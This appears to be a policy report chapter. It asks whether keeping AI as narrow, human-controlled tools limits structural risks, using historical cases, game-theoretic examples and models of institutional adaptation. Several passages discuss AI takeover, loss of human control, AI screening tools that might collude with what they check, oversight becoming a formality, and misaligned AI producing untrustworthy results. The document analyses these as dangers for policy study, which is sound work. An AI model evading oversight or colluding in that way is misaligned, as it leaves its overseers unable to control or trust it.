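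Rapid change can create pressure to attack even if it doesn't shorten a crisis. Van Evera distinguishes a pre-emptive war, in which a country tries to move before its enemy does, from a preventive war, in which it attacks now to avoid a harder fight later. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% in four years and was building railways towards Germany. In May 1914 the German chief of staff told the foreign secretary that Russia would be too strong in two or three years, and proposed provoking a war soon. If AI tools made military technology advance three times as fast, countries could gain and lose the lead more often, and a government that expected to lose it would have less time to find a peaceful solution.

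This danger depends on what leaders believe about the future as well as on how fast technology changes. Schuker notes that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would turn hostile. Van Evera thinks they would have worried much less about Russia's growth if they had known how strong defence was. Faster progress in defensive rather than offensive technology might therefore make preventive war less tempting.

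### Luck or learning

The nuclear record is limited evidence of how safe the world has been. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. The chance of lasting that long would have been 93% if the yearly risk of war were 0.1%, 46% if it were 1%, and about 10% if it were 3%. A yearly risk of 3% or more therefore looks unlikely, but we can't tell from the record whether the true figure was nearer to 0.1% or 1%, a tenfold difference that matters a great deal over centuries.

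There is good evidence that governments learned to manage nuclear weapons more safely. After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments improved their communications and became more careful about challenging each other directly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to roughly 12,000. Institutions caught up in these respects, but it took them decades.

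Learning was less consistent where decisions had to be made within minutes. After the false alarm of 1979, the Americans moved the testing of warning software to a separate building, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false alarm. Engineers could fix only the faults they knew about. Some of the agreements have also lapsed, including New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026. Deterrence and diplomacy seem to have made deliberate nuclear war less likely, while the handling of false alarms seems to have depended partly on the good judgement of a few officers and partly on luck.

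Historians remember these cases because they were so dangerous, so they are poor evidence of how often fast technology leads to disaster. The same railways and similar war plans existed during the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, the Bosnian crisis of 1908 and the Balkan crisis of 1912, and none of those caused a general war. In 1912 Austria-Hungary mobilised secretly near the Russian border, and Russian intelligence failed to notice. Including July 1914, one of the five crises led to general war. That rate is weak evidence about the effect of railways, because the great powers also went to war before they had any.

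Neither case shows whether faster invention is dangerous in general, because the railways of 1914 were old technology and the atomic bomb was a single wartime project. In both cases, delay could give an armed rival an advantage. A regulator who spends an extra year checking a new medicine may leave patients without treatment, but the delay doesn't give an enemy a military advantage. The pressure to move first is therefore a better guide to the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and perhaps fierce commercial races than to structural risk as a whole.

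### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats are trying to agree on rules for weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Governments had discussed the subject for 13 years when a UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Activists said that armed drones able to strike independently were already in use in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

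Opposition from some states was a bigger obstacle than drafting. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that an expert group had been revising a draft text since 2024, and that 42 countries said in September 2025 that it was a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and all 128 parties to the convention must agree.

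*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the viewpoint of a group campaigning for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both expressions, and they were gone by half past three. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, still called the result a significant achievement in such a divided world, and it does give the experts a deadline.

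The 13 years mostly reflect how long a country can hold out when it expects to gain from the weapons or fears that rivals will build them anyway, so they are a poor measure of how fast diplomats can think or write. Countries that want rules can avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as some observers now suggest. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines and had a treaty ready to sign within 14 months, in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

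## Whether human control of the tools makes this world safer

Most of the governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons want a person to control each decision to attack. Applied to every kind of AI, the same idea gives a reassuring argument about a world of narrow tools:

1. Each tool does what its operator directs.
2. Each operator answers to the law and to a conscience.
3. People therefore control what each tool does.
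4. People therefore control the overall result.

The argument's last step fails even if the earlier steps are true. In a traffic jam, every driver controls a car and most obey the law, but nobody chose the jam and no driver can end it. Controlling one part doesn't give anyone control over the overall result, which requires the ability to compare the possible results and bring about the one they prefer.

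### Two firms that cut their testing

Suppose two firms use AI design tools to develop rival food preservatives. Each can test its product for a year or for three months. If they launch together, each earns $50 million. A firm that launches nine months ahead takes $30 million of sales from its rival. But a product tested for only three months may prove harmful, and then shoppers will stop trusting both brands. On average, each such product costs each firm $20 million.

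The table gives the profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first:

| | B tests for a year | B tests for three months |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for a year** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A tests for three months** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B tests fully, A earns 60 by cutting its tests and 50 by completing them. If B cuts its tests, A earns 10 by cutting its own and nothing by completing them. A earns more by cutting its tests whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both firms therefore cut their tests and earn 10 each, when they could have earned 50 each by testing fully. The table does not include the additional harm to shoppers.

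The managers have complete control of their tools and can read every result and stop either launch. A conscientious manager at A could insist on the full year, but A would then earn nothing and B's preservative would still reach the shops. One careful manager at least halves the danger when there are two firms, but removes only a twentieth of it when there are 20 similar firms.

The pressure to cut tests depends on how fast products change. In this example, a firm gains by cutting them whenever the head start is worth more than $20 million, the loss it brings on itself by doing so. If a preservative sells for ten years, a nine-month lead is a small part of its life and might be worth only $4 million, so both firms would test fully. If AI design tools make each product obsolete in 18 months, the same lead covers half of its life. Faster invention can therefore make a safe market dangerous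 even when managers are no greedier than before.

Law can change the outcome. A rule requiring a year's testing would raise each firm's profit from $10 million to $50 million, so both firms should welcome it. A court could also make a careless firm pay for its rival's loss, in which case cutting tests would cost $40 million, more than the head start is worth. But the court would have to work out which product did the damage, and the firms would have to expect to be held liable before they launched. The second premise, that operators answer to the law, is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the law is up to date. Real firms also care about their reputations and deal with each other for years, which sometimes lets them cooperate without a law.

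### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, though nobody has shown that any trading program departed from its owner's instructions. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

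The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2.32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. It set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

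This setting created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few buyers were keeping the contracts. By 2.45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

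Individual shares were still falling. The SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) counts over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for as much as $100,000. By 3.08 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, explains why the buyers disappeared. Trading firms told the SEC that prices were moving too fast and that they had reached their own limits on risk and losses. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and they were reluctant to trade even if the data were right, so they reduced their trading or stopped. Procter &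 Gamble's shares went from being down 23% to being down 36% in a minute, and in that time nobody spent the roughly $25 million needed to buy the shares on offer.

Each firm could stop its own tools, which is the control the reassuring argument depends on. Many firms did stop them, but when so many did so separately, they removed the buyers the market needed. Berman compares this to a stadium, where everyone can see if all the spectators stand or all sit, but not if half stand and half sit. The five-second pause helped because it applied to everyone at once.

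One could still call the crash an accident caused by a careless user. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the same fund had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using a program set to take account of price and time. If it had used those settings again, it would probably have avoided this crash. There was also some misuse. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit".

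Chilton's conclusion fits the evidence best. Orders to buy E-Mini contracts had fallen from about 100,000 that morning to under 50,000 before the fund's program sold anything. Another large sale could have caused similar trouble in such a thin market, so better settings at one fund would have removed this trigger but left much of the risk.

The regulators took nearly five months to explain those 36 minutes. The SEC spent three of those months combining the exchanges' records, which were all in different formats, into one database. Within weeks of the crash, it approved a trial rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. In 2012 it approved a pilot of a more refined system, the "limit up/limit down" (LULD) Plan, which blocks trades outside a moving price band, and in 2019 it made the plan permanent. The market already had circuit breakers that could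 halt all trading, but they had not triggered in 2010 because they required a fall of at least 10%. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that the SEC lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%. These breakers halted the whole market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

A circuit breaker, which pauses trading, is a form of human control over the market as a whole. People set the rule in advance, and a machine applies it faster than any person could. The remedy suits markets unusually well because trading passes through a few exchanges and prices can recover. Kirilenko and colleagues think that flash crashes probably do little lasting harm to the way markets work. The same remedy would not work for a released microbe, which nobody could pause or return to its earlier state.

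### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Some inventions might do damage that no civilisation could reverse. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

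Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most abhorred crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, especially where national security is at stake. People's motives vary widely, with many pursuing their own interests and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

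He describes four types of vulnerability, none of which depends on a machine having goals of its own. In the type he nicknames "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes easy. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, but it might have turned out that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. If ten million people could make such a bomb and only one in a million wanted to use it, there would still be ten bombers. Human control does not help here, because the tools would work as well for those ten people as for anyone else.

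In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, a few powerful states gain a strong reason to attack. This could have happened in the Cold War if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. In his "worse global warming" scenario, many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, in which ordinary driving and heating warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.

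The remaining type is bad luck, in which a technology has a hidden flaw that even cooperating experts miss. American scientists expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of six megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. During the Second World War, American scientists had calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

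Rivalry can turn such a gamble into a structural risk. Bostrom supposes that the wartime scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, even though the scientists and generals had full control of the equipment.

Bostrom lists four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Policing good enough to stop every potential bomber would mean constant surveillance everywhere, so however much control people already had over machines, protection would involve far more control of people. A worldwide surveillance system would also be terrible if a tyrant inherited it. Bostrom accepts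 that other considerations might outweigh his and presents the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is very hard to test. It gives no date, so another century of survival would not rule out a future invention that devastates civilization. New inventions can also remove a vulnerability, as a good enough vaccine might for an engineered disease. Bostrom's types of vulnerability show how a world could be ruined even if people control their tools. This refutes the reassuring argument, but it doesn't show how likely ruin is.

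### What human control does achieve

The largest benefit of human control is that machines do not take over. Many researchers consider this the worst danger from advanced AI, and nobody can yet promise to prevent it. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees "significant limitations" in present safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A world with only narrow tools avoids this danger. For anyone who thinks loss of control is likely, this advantage could outweigh all the structural dangers combined.

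Human control also leaves somebody to hold responsible. If a preservative poisons people, a court can identify the firm that chose to sell it, and insurers can charge careless firms more. Neither requires a new statute. Liability works less well when many lawful products do harm only in combination, because each seller can truthfully say that its own product was safe.

The power to stop is most useful early, as it was with the signature scheme HAWK. Stopping gets harder once customers have built their businesses around a product, and harder still if a rival would gain from the delay.

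Finally, the pace of human work limits how fast technology changes, which gives institutions more time. The earlier estimate that narrow tools might speed up technology by 1.5 to 3 times depends largely on some work staying at human pace. But nobody designed this limit for safety, and competition tends to weaken it, because a laboratory that relies less on its people may overtake one that does not.

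### Whether oversight can keep up with research

Drexler argued that people can oversee fast AI research without slowing it, because they can guide or monitor the work from outside while it continues. He also distinguished basic research, such as developing a better training method, from applications, which act directly on the world. A new training method harms nobody until somebody builds a product with it, so checks can take place between the research and its application.

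This is a good argument about basic AI research, and Drexler limited it to that. He put applications "beyond the scope" of the discussion and remarked that many would need extensive human involvement. New drugs, weapons and pesticides are all applications, so the argument does not cover most of the dangers in a world of narrow tools.

Monitoring research from outside avoids delay partly because most of the work goes unread. Suppose automated laboratories produce 1,000 results a day, of which five are dangerous, and a reviewer has time to read ten. A reviewer who picks at random will find about one in a hundred of the dangerous results, so the oversight doesn't slow the research but achieves almost nothing.

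Drexler would answer by using AI for the checking too, so that scarce human attention goes where it matters. If a screening tool passes 20 results a day to two reviewers and includes nine-tenths of the dangerous ones, only one dangerous result goes unreviewed every two days, which is a large improvement. In a world of narrow tools, the reviewers also needn't worry that the screening tool is secretly helping the tools it checks. But it may miss new kinds of danger, which are most likely to come from new technology.

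Drexler considered human oversight of engineering design "a source of value", because the designer has to find out what the client wants. This gives firms a commercial reason to keep people involved. But such oversight protects clients much better than it protects anyone else. A client who orders a cheaper preservative will readily discuss its taste and shelf life, but has less reason to discuss its effect on rivers. Drexler also warned that systems that give people what they think they want can still cause "enormous problems".

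### Whether competition makes people hand over decisions

Drexler accepted that competition pushes people to hand over fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. He thought strategic decisions were different because more is at stake, there is usually more time, and quality matters more than speed. A system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, so a leader could use its advice without giving up authority. If a crisis left little time, the leader could scan the options and make a "quick, gut choice".

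He was probably right that presidents and company directors will want to keep their authority. But tactical decisions can determine strategic ones. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser still had the authority to send his army against Russia alone, but his chief of staff told him that the railway plan made this impossible. The flash crash consisted entirely of tactical decisions, which together produced a result no board of directors had considered.

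People also have rather weak control when they choose by gut feeling from a list of options. Whoever writes the list, or sets the criteria for the system that writes it, has already made most of the decision. Drexler recognised part of this problem when he pointed out that developers competing for customers may end up with systems that give appealing but harmful advice.

In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the computer scientist Andrew Critch drew a more pessimistic conclusion about competition. He described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue in much the same way whichever people or machines carry them out. In his main story, companies automate their management one after another, because those that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. This happens without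 any single machine rebelling, and a company that withdraws is soon replaced.

Critch's automated managers go well beyond narrow tools, and his story is not evidence that events would go this way. Customers, voters and competition authorities have often changed what companies do, and they would presumably object long before the water ran out. His idea is still useful for a world of tools because it shifts attention from whether each participant behaves well to whether the process would continue without them. In the preservative example it would, since a third firm could replace any firm that insisted on full testing.

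### When oversight becomes a formality

A person can sign every decision without controlling any of them if there is too little time to review each one. Suppose an official works eight hours a day and has 40 applications to approve, each prepared by an AI tool. That leaves 12 minutes for each. If the tool starts to produce ten times as many, the official still has the same legal powers but, with only 72 seconds per application, no longer has time to use them.

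Accurate tools make human review harder in one respect. If the tool makes one serious mistake in 1,000 applications, an official who checks 40 a day will see one about every 25 working days. Few people can stay alert for that long when they almost never find anything. Investigators found this kind of complacency in Uber's test driver. The official also needs some evidence that does not come from the tool, and must be able to refuse without being ruined. A reviewer whose employer loses a contract with every refusal will learn to refuse less often.

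The number of refusals is a poor measure of human oversight, because a reviewer with an excellent tool should refuse very little. A better test is to add applications with known faults and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this by adding false images of weapons to the X-ray pictures their screeners watch. An agency that tested its officials this way could learn that their oversight was failing before an accident happened. It would then have to give them more time for each case. A firm that gave its own reviewers more time when other firms did not would face the same temptation as the two preservative makers.

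### The case for stopping at tools

Some people want to keep AI as a tool on purpose. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high capability, so developers should build systems that lack at least one of the three. This allows more than narrow tools, since a broad system that only answers questions would qualify. Aguirre compares such systems to a chainsaw, and systems that combine all three properties to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can hurt people too, but it is not dangerous by nature in the way a tiger is.

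To keep humans in control, Aguirre wants people to make the key decisions themselves and any autonomous system to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. One way to get such a guarantee is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as an off switch that always works. Engineers can already do this for short programs, and AI that writes proofs should make it possible for longer ones.

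He expects tools to deliver nearly all the benefits, because the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers who could do far more with better tools. Some cures would come later, which he calls "a real cost". In return, humanity could wait until it knew how to build general AI safely, and almost everyone would still be alive to benefit from it.

Aguirre accepts that a world of tools would not be safe. The dangers he discusses include tools that give any criminal the equivalent of a skilled and loyal team of chemists, machines that impersonate people, large job losses and personalised manipulation. He notes that society might not have much time to adapt to such tools. When he considers whether people could manage them, he answers "a clear...maybe", given will and coordination.

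The difficulty is in meeting that condition. A proof that the off switch works would not have helped the preservative makers, because they could already switch everything off. The plan also needs coordination, since a country that stops at tools must either trust its rivals to stop there too or be able to check that they have. Aguirre proposes ways to check, such as security features built into AI chips, but governments would still have to agree on them.

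The Foresight Institute's Tool AI pathway, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, tries to picture such a world in more detail. It draws on interviews with experts and describes powerful systems with limited agency that assist people instead of acting on their own. Aguirre contributed to it, so it is not an independent check on his argument. The Foresight Institute says that its scenarios, which run to 2035, are "not predictions or endorsements". It published them with forecasting questions about key milestones, so people can at least check whether events are moving that way.

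Britain has since made permanent human control a diplomatic aim. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that on 30 November Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham fears that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. The compact would have four parts. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and intervene when it goes wrong. Second, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check them. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

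If the compact worked, it would keep the world closer to the one this report describes. It mostly covers what AI systems do, and would have less effect on what people lawfully do with them. A country could meet all four conditions and still have an approvals office with 300 applications and only enough staff to handle 30. The disclosure rules could help somewhat, because officials who hear of problems early have more time to respond.

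### Compared with a world that has general AI

Whether human control makes the world safer depends on the alternative. General AI could be aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its users intend, or it could pursue something else. The entries in this table are judgements, and they compare the worlds one danger at a time:

| Danger | Only narrow tools | Aligned general AI | Misaligned general AI |
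|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take control | Ruled out | Unlikely while alignment holds | Possible, and perhaps permanent |
| Misuse | Needs some skill | Needs less skill, unless the system refuses | As with aligned AI, or worse |
| Rivals cut testing | Likely where speed pays | Likely, but AI could help them agree | Likely, with test results nobody can trust |
| Pressure to strike first | Present | Faster weapons, but better warning and advice | Severe, with unreliable advice |
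| Loss of work | Some occupations at a time | Possibly most cognitive work | Possibly most cognitive work |
| Concentrated power | Owners still need many employees | Owners need few employees | Owners may lose power to the machines |
| Overloaded institutions | Moderate growth in problems | Many more problems, and much more help | Many more problems, and unsafe help |

Narrow tools are clearly safer than misaligned general AI, but the comparison with aligned general AI is much closer. On work and power, narrow tools are probably safer, because an owner who still needs thousands of skilled people has to keep them willing, and they can refuse to do something terrible. General AI that could do every job would remove that check.

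The best argument for general AI is that institutions are overloaded. General AI could give every approvals office the equivalent of thousands of competent staff. It could look for harmful combinations of products, draft treaties and work out how each side could check the other's compliance. It might also bring ten times as many new problems, but if it made handling them ten times faster, the backlog would stay the same. Aguirre writes that it is hard to see how more powerful systems would help, except "by putting them in charge and hoping for the best", but an aligned system could also help as an adviser, much as Drexler proposed.

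Two things limit that help. First, aligning each adviser with its user is again control of the parts. If both preservative makers have an aligned adviser, each adviser may correctly advise its firm that cutting the tests will raise profit. The advisers could also recommend a binding agreement that would benefit both firms and offer to write it, but somebody would still have to enforce it. Second, human consent takes time. An adviser can draft a treaty in a minute, but a parliament will still want months to debate it. To get the full benefit of the speed, people would have to give up control and let the machine decide.

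The choice also depends on how likely alignment is to fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a world of narrow tools has a 2% chance of a structural catastrophe over a century, and that aligned general AI would halve it. Building general AI would then lower the risk by one percentage point, so on safety grounds alone it would make sense only if the chance of losing control were below about 1%. If the structural risk were 20%, that threshold would be about 10%. Nobody knows either figure well. But safety methods can improve while people wait, and losing control might be permanent, so there is a good case for staying with tools for now, as long as the structural risks are small enough to tolerate.

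## Whether institutions can adapt faster

The structural risk in a world of tools depends a good deal on handling time, which institutions may be able to shorten. Responding to a problem has five stages: noticing it, analysing it, deciding what to do, gaining the consent of those who must vote for, fund or obey the decision, and carrying it out.

### Which stages AI tools can shorten

Amdahl's law limits governments as it limits laboratories. Once tools have shortened the easy stages, the others take up most of the time. The table divides a five-year response into its stages. Both columns are guesses, but the pattern would survive fairly large changes to them:

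| Stage | Months now | Months with good AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 12 | 4 |
| Analysing | 12 | 3 |
| Deciding | 6 | 4 |
| Gaining consent | 12 | 10 |
| Carrying out | 18 | 14 |
| Total | 60 | 35 |

The response becomes about 1.7 times as fast. By the earlier backlog calculation, that would be enough if technology sped up 1.5 times, which requires a handling time of 40 months, but not if it sped up threefold, which requires 20 months. Even tools that completed the first two stages instantly but changed nothing else would leave a handling time of 36 months.

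Institutions are often slower to act on a threat than to notice it. On 31 December 2019 BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports for signs of disease, warned its clients about unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Wuhan's health authority announced the cases the same day. Most European governments ordered their lockdowns in March, more than two months later, so an even earlier alarm would have shortened the delay by only days.

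Public bodies have gained most so far in analysis. In 2025 the British government tested Consult, a tool that sorts the public's answers to a consultation into themes, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Experts who checked the results found them close to their own. The government runs about 500 consultations a year and hopes the tool will save 75,000 days of work. But Consult does not shorten the consultation period itself, which may last 12 weeks because people need time to hear about the consultation and reply. In the same year, the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, and employees soon told CNN that it sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Models have improved since then, but a reviewer still has to check anything on which a patient's life may depend.

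Tools can help people agree, up to a point. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, which read the opinions of small groups of British people on political questions and wrote statements meant to win their support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But nobody in the experiments had to give up money or a job. Consent usually takes time because the people who stand to lose bargain for compensation, go to court or wait for the next election. Victorian ratepayers, for example, could vote against paying for sewers even when they could read how many people were dying in their towns.

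The replacement of lead water pipes in Flint, Michigan, shows how a tool can help with the last stage. Researchers at the University of Michigan built a model to predict which houses had dangerous pipes. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in 2019 that crews found pipes to replace at about 70% of the homes where they dug in 2017. The city and a new contractor then stopped using the model, partly because residents did not want to hear that their street could wait. In 2018 the crews found pipes to replace at only about 15% of homes. The model had prevented thousands of unnecessary excavations, but workers still had to dig up the dangerous pipes, and the programme still needed residents to accept a computer's estimate about their own house.

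Some of the best ways to save time, such as running stages side by side, have little to do with AI. Developers of Covid-19 vaccines overlapped trials normally run in sequence, governments paid for production before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and regulators read the results as they arrived. Britain authorised its first vaccine less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Overlapping the work this way was very expensive, and governments could hardly do it for 12 new problems every year.

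Institutions can also speed up by hiring more staff. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that let it employ more reviewers, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. The Government Accountability Office found that the median time for approval, which is one stage of bringing a drug to market, fell for standard new drugs from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, without any use of AI.

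### Preparing before the problem arrives

Work that institutions finish in advance does not add to the lag at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes six kinds of preparation, two of which concern who holds power. Governments could spread data centres and the supply chain for chips across democratic countries, and voters and boards could try to put responsible people in charge of the most advanced AI. The other four shorten later responses more directly:

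- building and testing AI tools for forecasting, advice and negotiation before anyone needs them urgently
- removing the procurement rules and other bureaucracy that keep officials from using such tools
- starting to design institutions for new subjects, such as property in space and the rights of digital beings
- teaching more people what may be coming, so that they need less time to catch up when they have to decide

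A sceptic might prefer to wait, since better AI should make most of this work easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some of it can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today will help patients only until the AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because they expect both to come late.

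Other work has to start early. Some problems could arrive before the AI that would help solve them, for example if a group uses moderately capable systems to seize power. Others will arrive later, but the chance to prevent them comes before that AI is available. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could last for decades, as the last significant agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiating treaties and training people also take years, whatever tools are available.

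People may also find it easier to agree on rules before they know who will gain from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. Each might value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. For the same reason, two firms racing to launch a food preservative should settle on a testing rule before either knows who is ahead.

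MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for waiting assumes that aligned superintelligence will eventually do the work. If only narrow tools exist, it never arrives, so people can leave less for later. They can still reasonably postpone an analysis that next year's software will finish in an afternoon, but they have much less reason to postpone training inspectors, passing enabling laws or setting money aside. These measures would also help with problems nobody has foreseen, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there will be many. Someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the following century would have missed much of it.

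### A rule that updates itself

A legislature can also approve a rule once, along with a procedure for changing it later. This approach is called adaptive regulation. A clear example is how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission sets compulsory standards for cribs, high chairs and pushchairs. It largely adopts standards from ASTM International, a private body whose committees include manufacturers, consumer groups and officials. Under a 2011 law, ASTM notifies the commission whenever it revises one of these standards. The new version becomes compulsory 180 days later unless the commission decides, within 90 days, that the change does not improve safety. The standards can therefore change without the official action that a rule change normally requires.

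Six months is much shorter than the seven years the workplace safety regulator took on average, but it excludes the time ASTM spends writing the revision. The procedure also gives some lawmaking power to a private committee that includes manufacturers.

A bigger limitation is that the procedure revises rules only for products they already cover. It is good at keeping a sound rule current, but new technology often produces things that no existing rule describes. In 2009, for example, Fisher-Price began to sell the Rock 'n Play, a padded seat in which babies slept at an angle. It didn't fit the standards for cribs or bassinets, and in 2015 ASTM issued a separate standard that allowed slopes of up to 30 degrees. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of the seats in 2019, after reports of more than 30 infant deaths.

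### Why learning favours a slow start

Institutions also have more time if people adopt a new technology gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have harmful uses that outweigh its benefits, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models were harming pupils.

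Nobody knows at the start whether the harm exists. If it does, it has the same chance of appearing each year, so every quiet year is weak evidence that it doesn't. Let μ (mu) be the probability that a disaster will happen, as people judge it, and λ the yearly rate at which a real danger would show itself. While nothing goes wrong,

rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ)

If the Probability that the danger is real (μ) starts at 20%, and a real danger would cause disasters at a rate (λ) of 0.1 a year, ten years without a disaster bring μ down to about 8%, and 20 bring it down to about 3%. If every sector adopted the technology at once, a disaster during those years would leave many of them unable to give it up. It is better to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and extend the technology as confidence grows. Under conditions Acemoglu and Lensman consider reasonable, adoption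 should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the danger isn't real.

Faster productivity growth can call for slower adoption. A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × cost of being trapped

where η (eta) is the chance that it cannot switch back. Suppose that a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology, which improves by 1% a year, and 110 with the new one. After a disaster, a trapped sector would do damage worth 165 a year, so its net output would be −55. At a discount rate of 5%, the old output it gives up is worth 100/(0.05 − 0.01), or 2,500. If the new technology improves by 2% a year, the net damage is worth 55/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 1,830. The total cost of being trapped is then about 4,330. With λ at 0.1 and η at 0.5, the sector should switch when μ falls below 4.6%. If the new technology improves by 4% a year, the net damage is worth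 5,500, the total cost is 8,000, and the sector should hold out until μ is below 2.5%.

This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. The result does not hold at every moment, because faster growth widens the new technology's lead over the old one, and for a while this can favour switching sooner.

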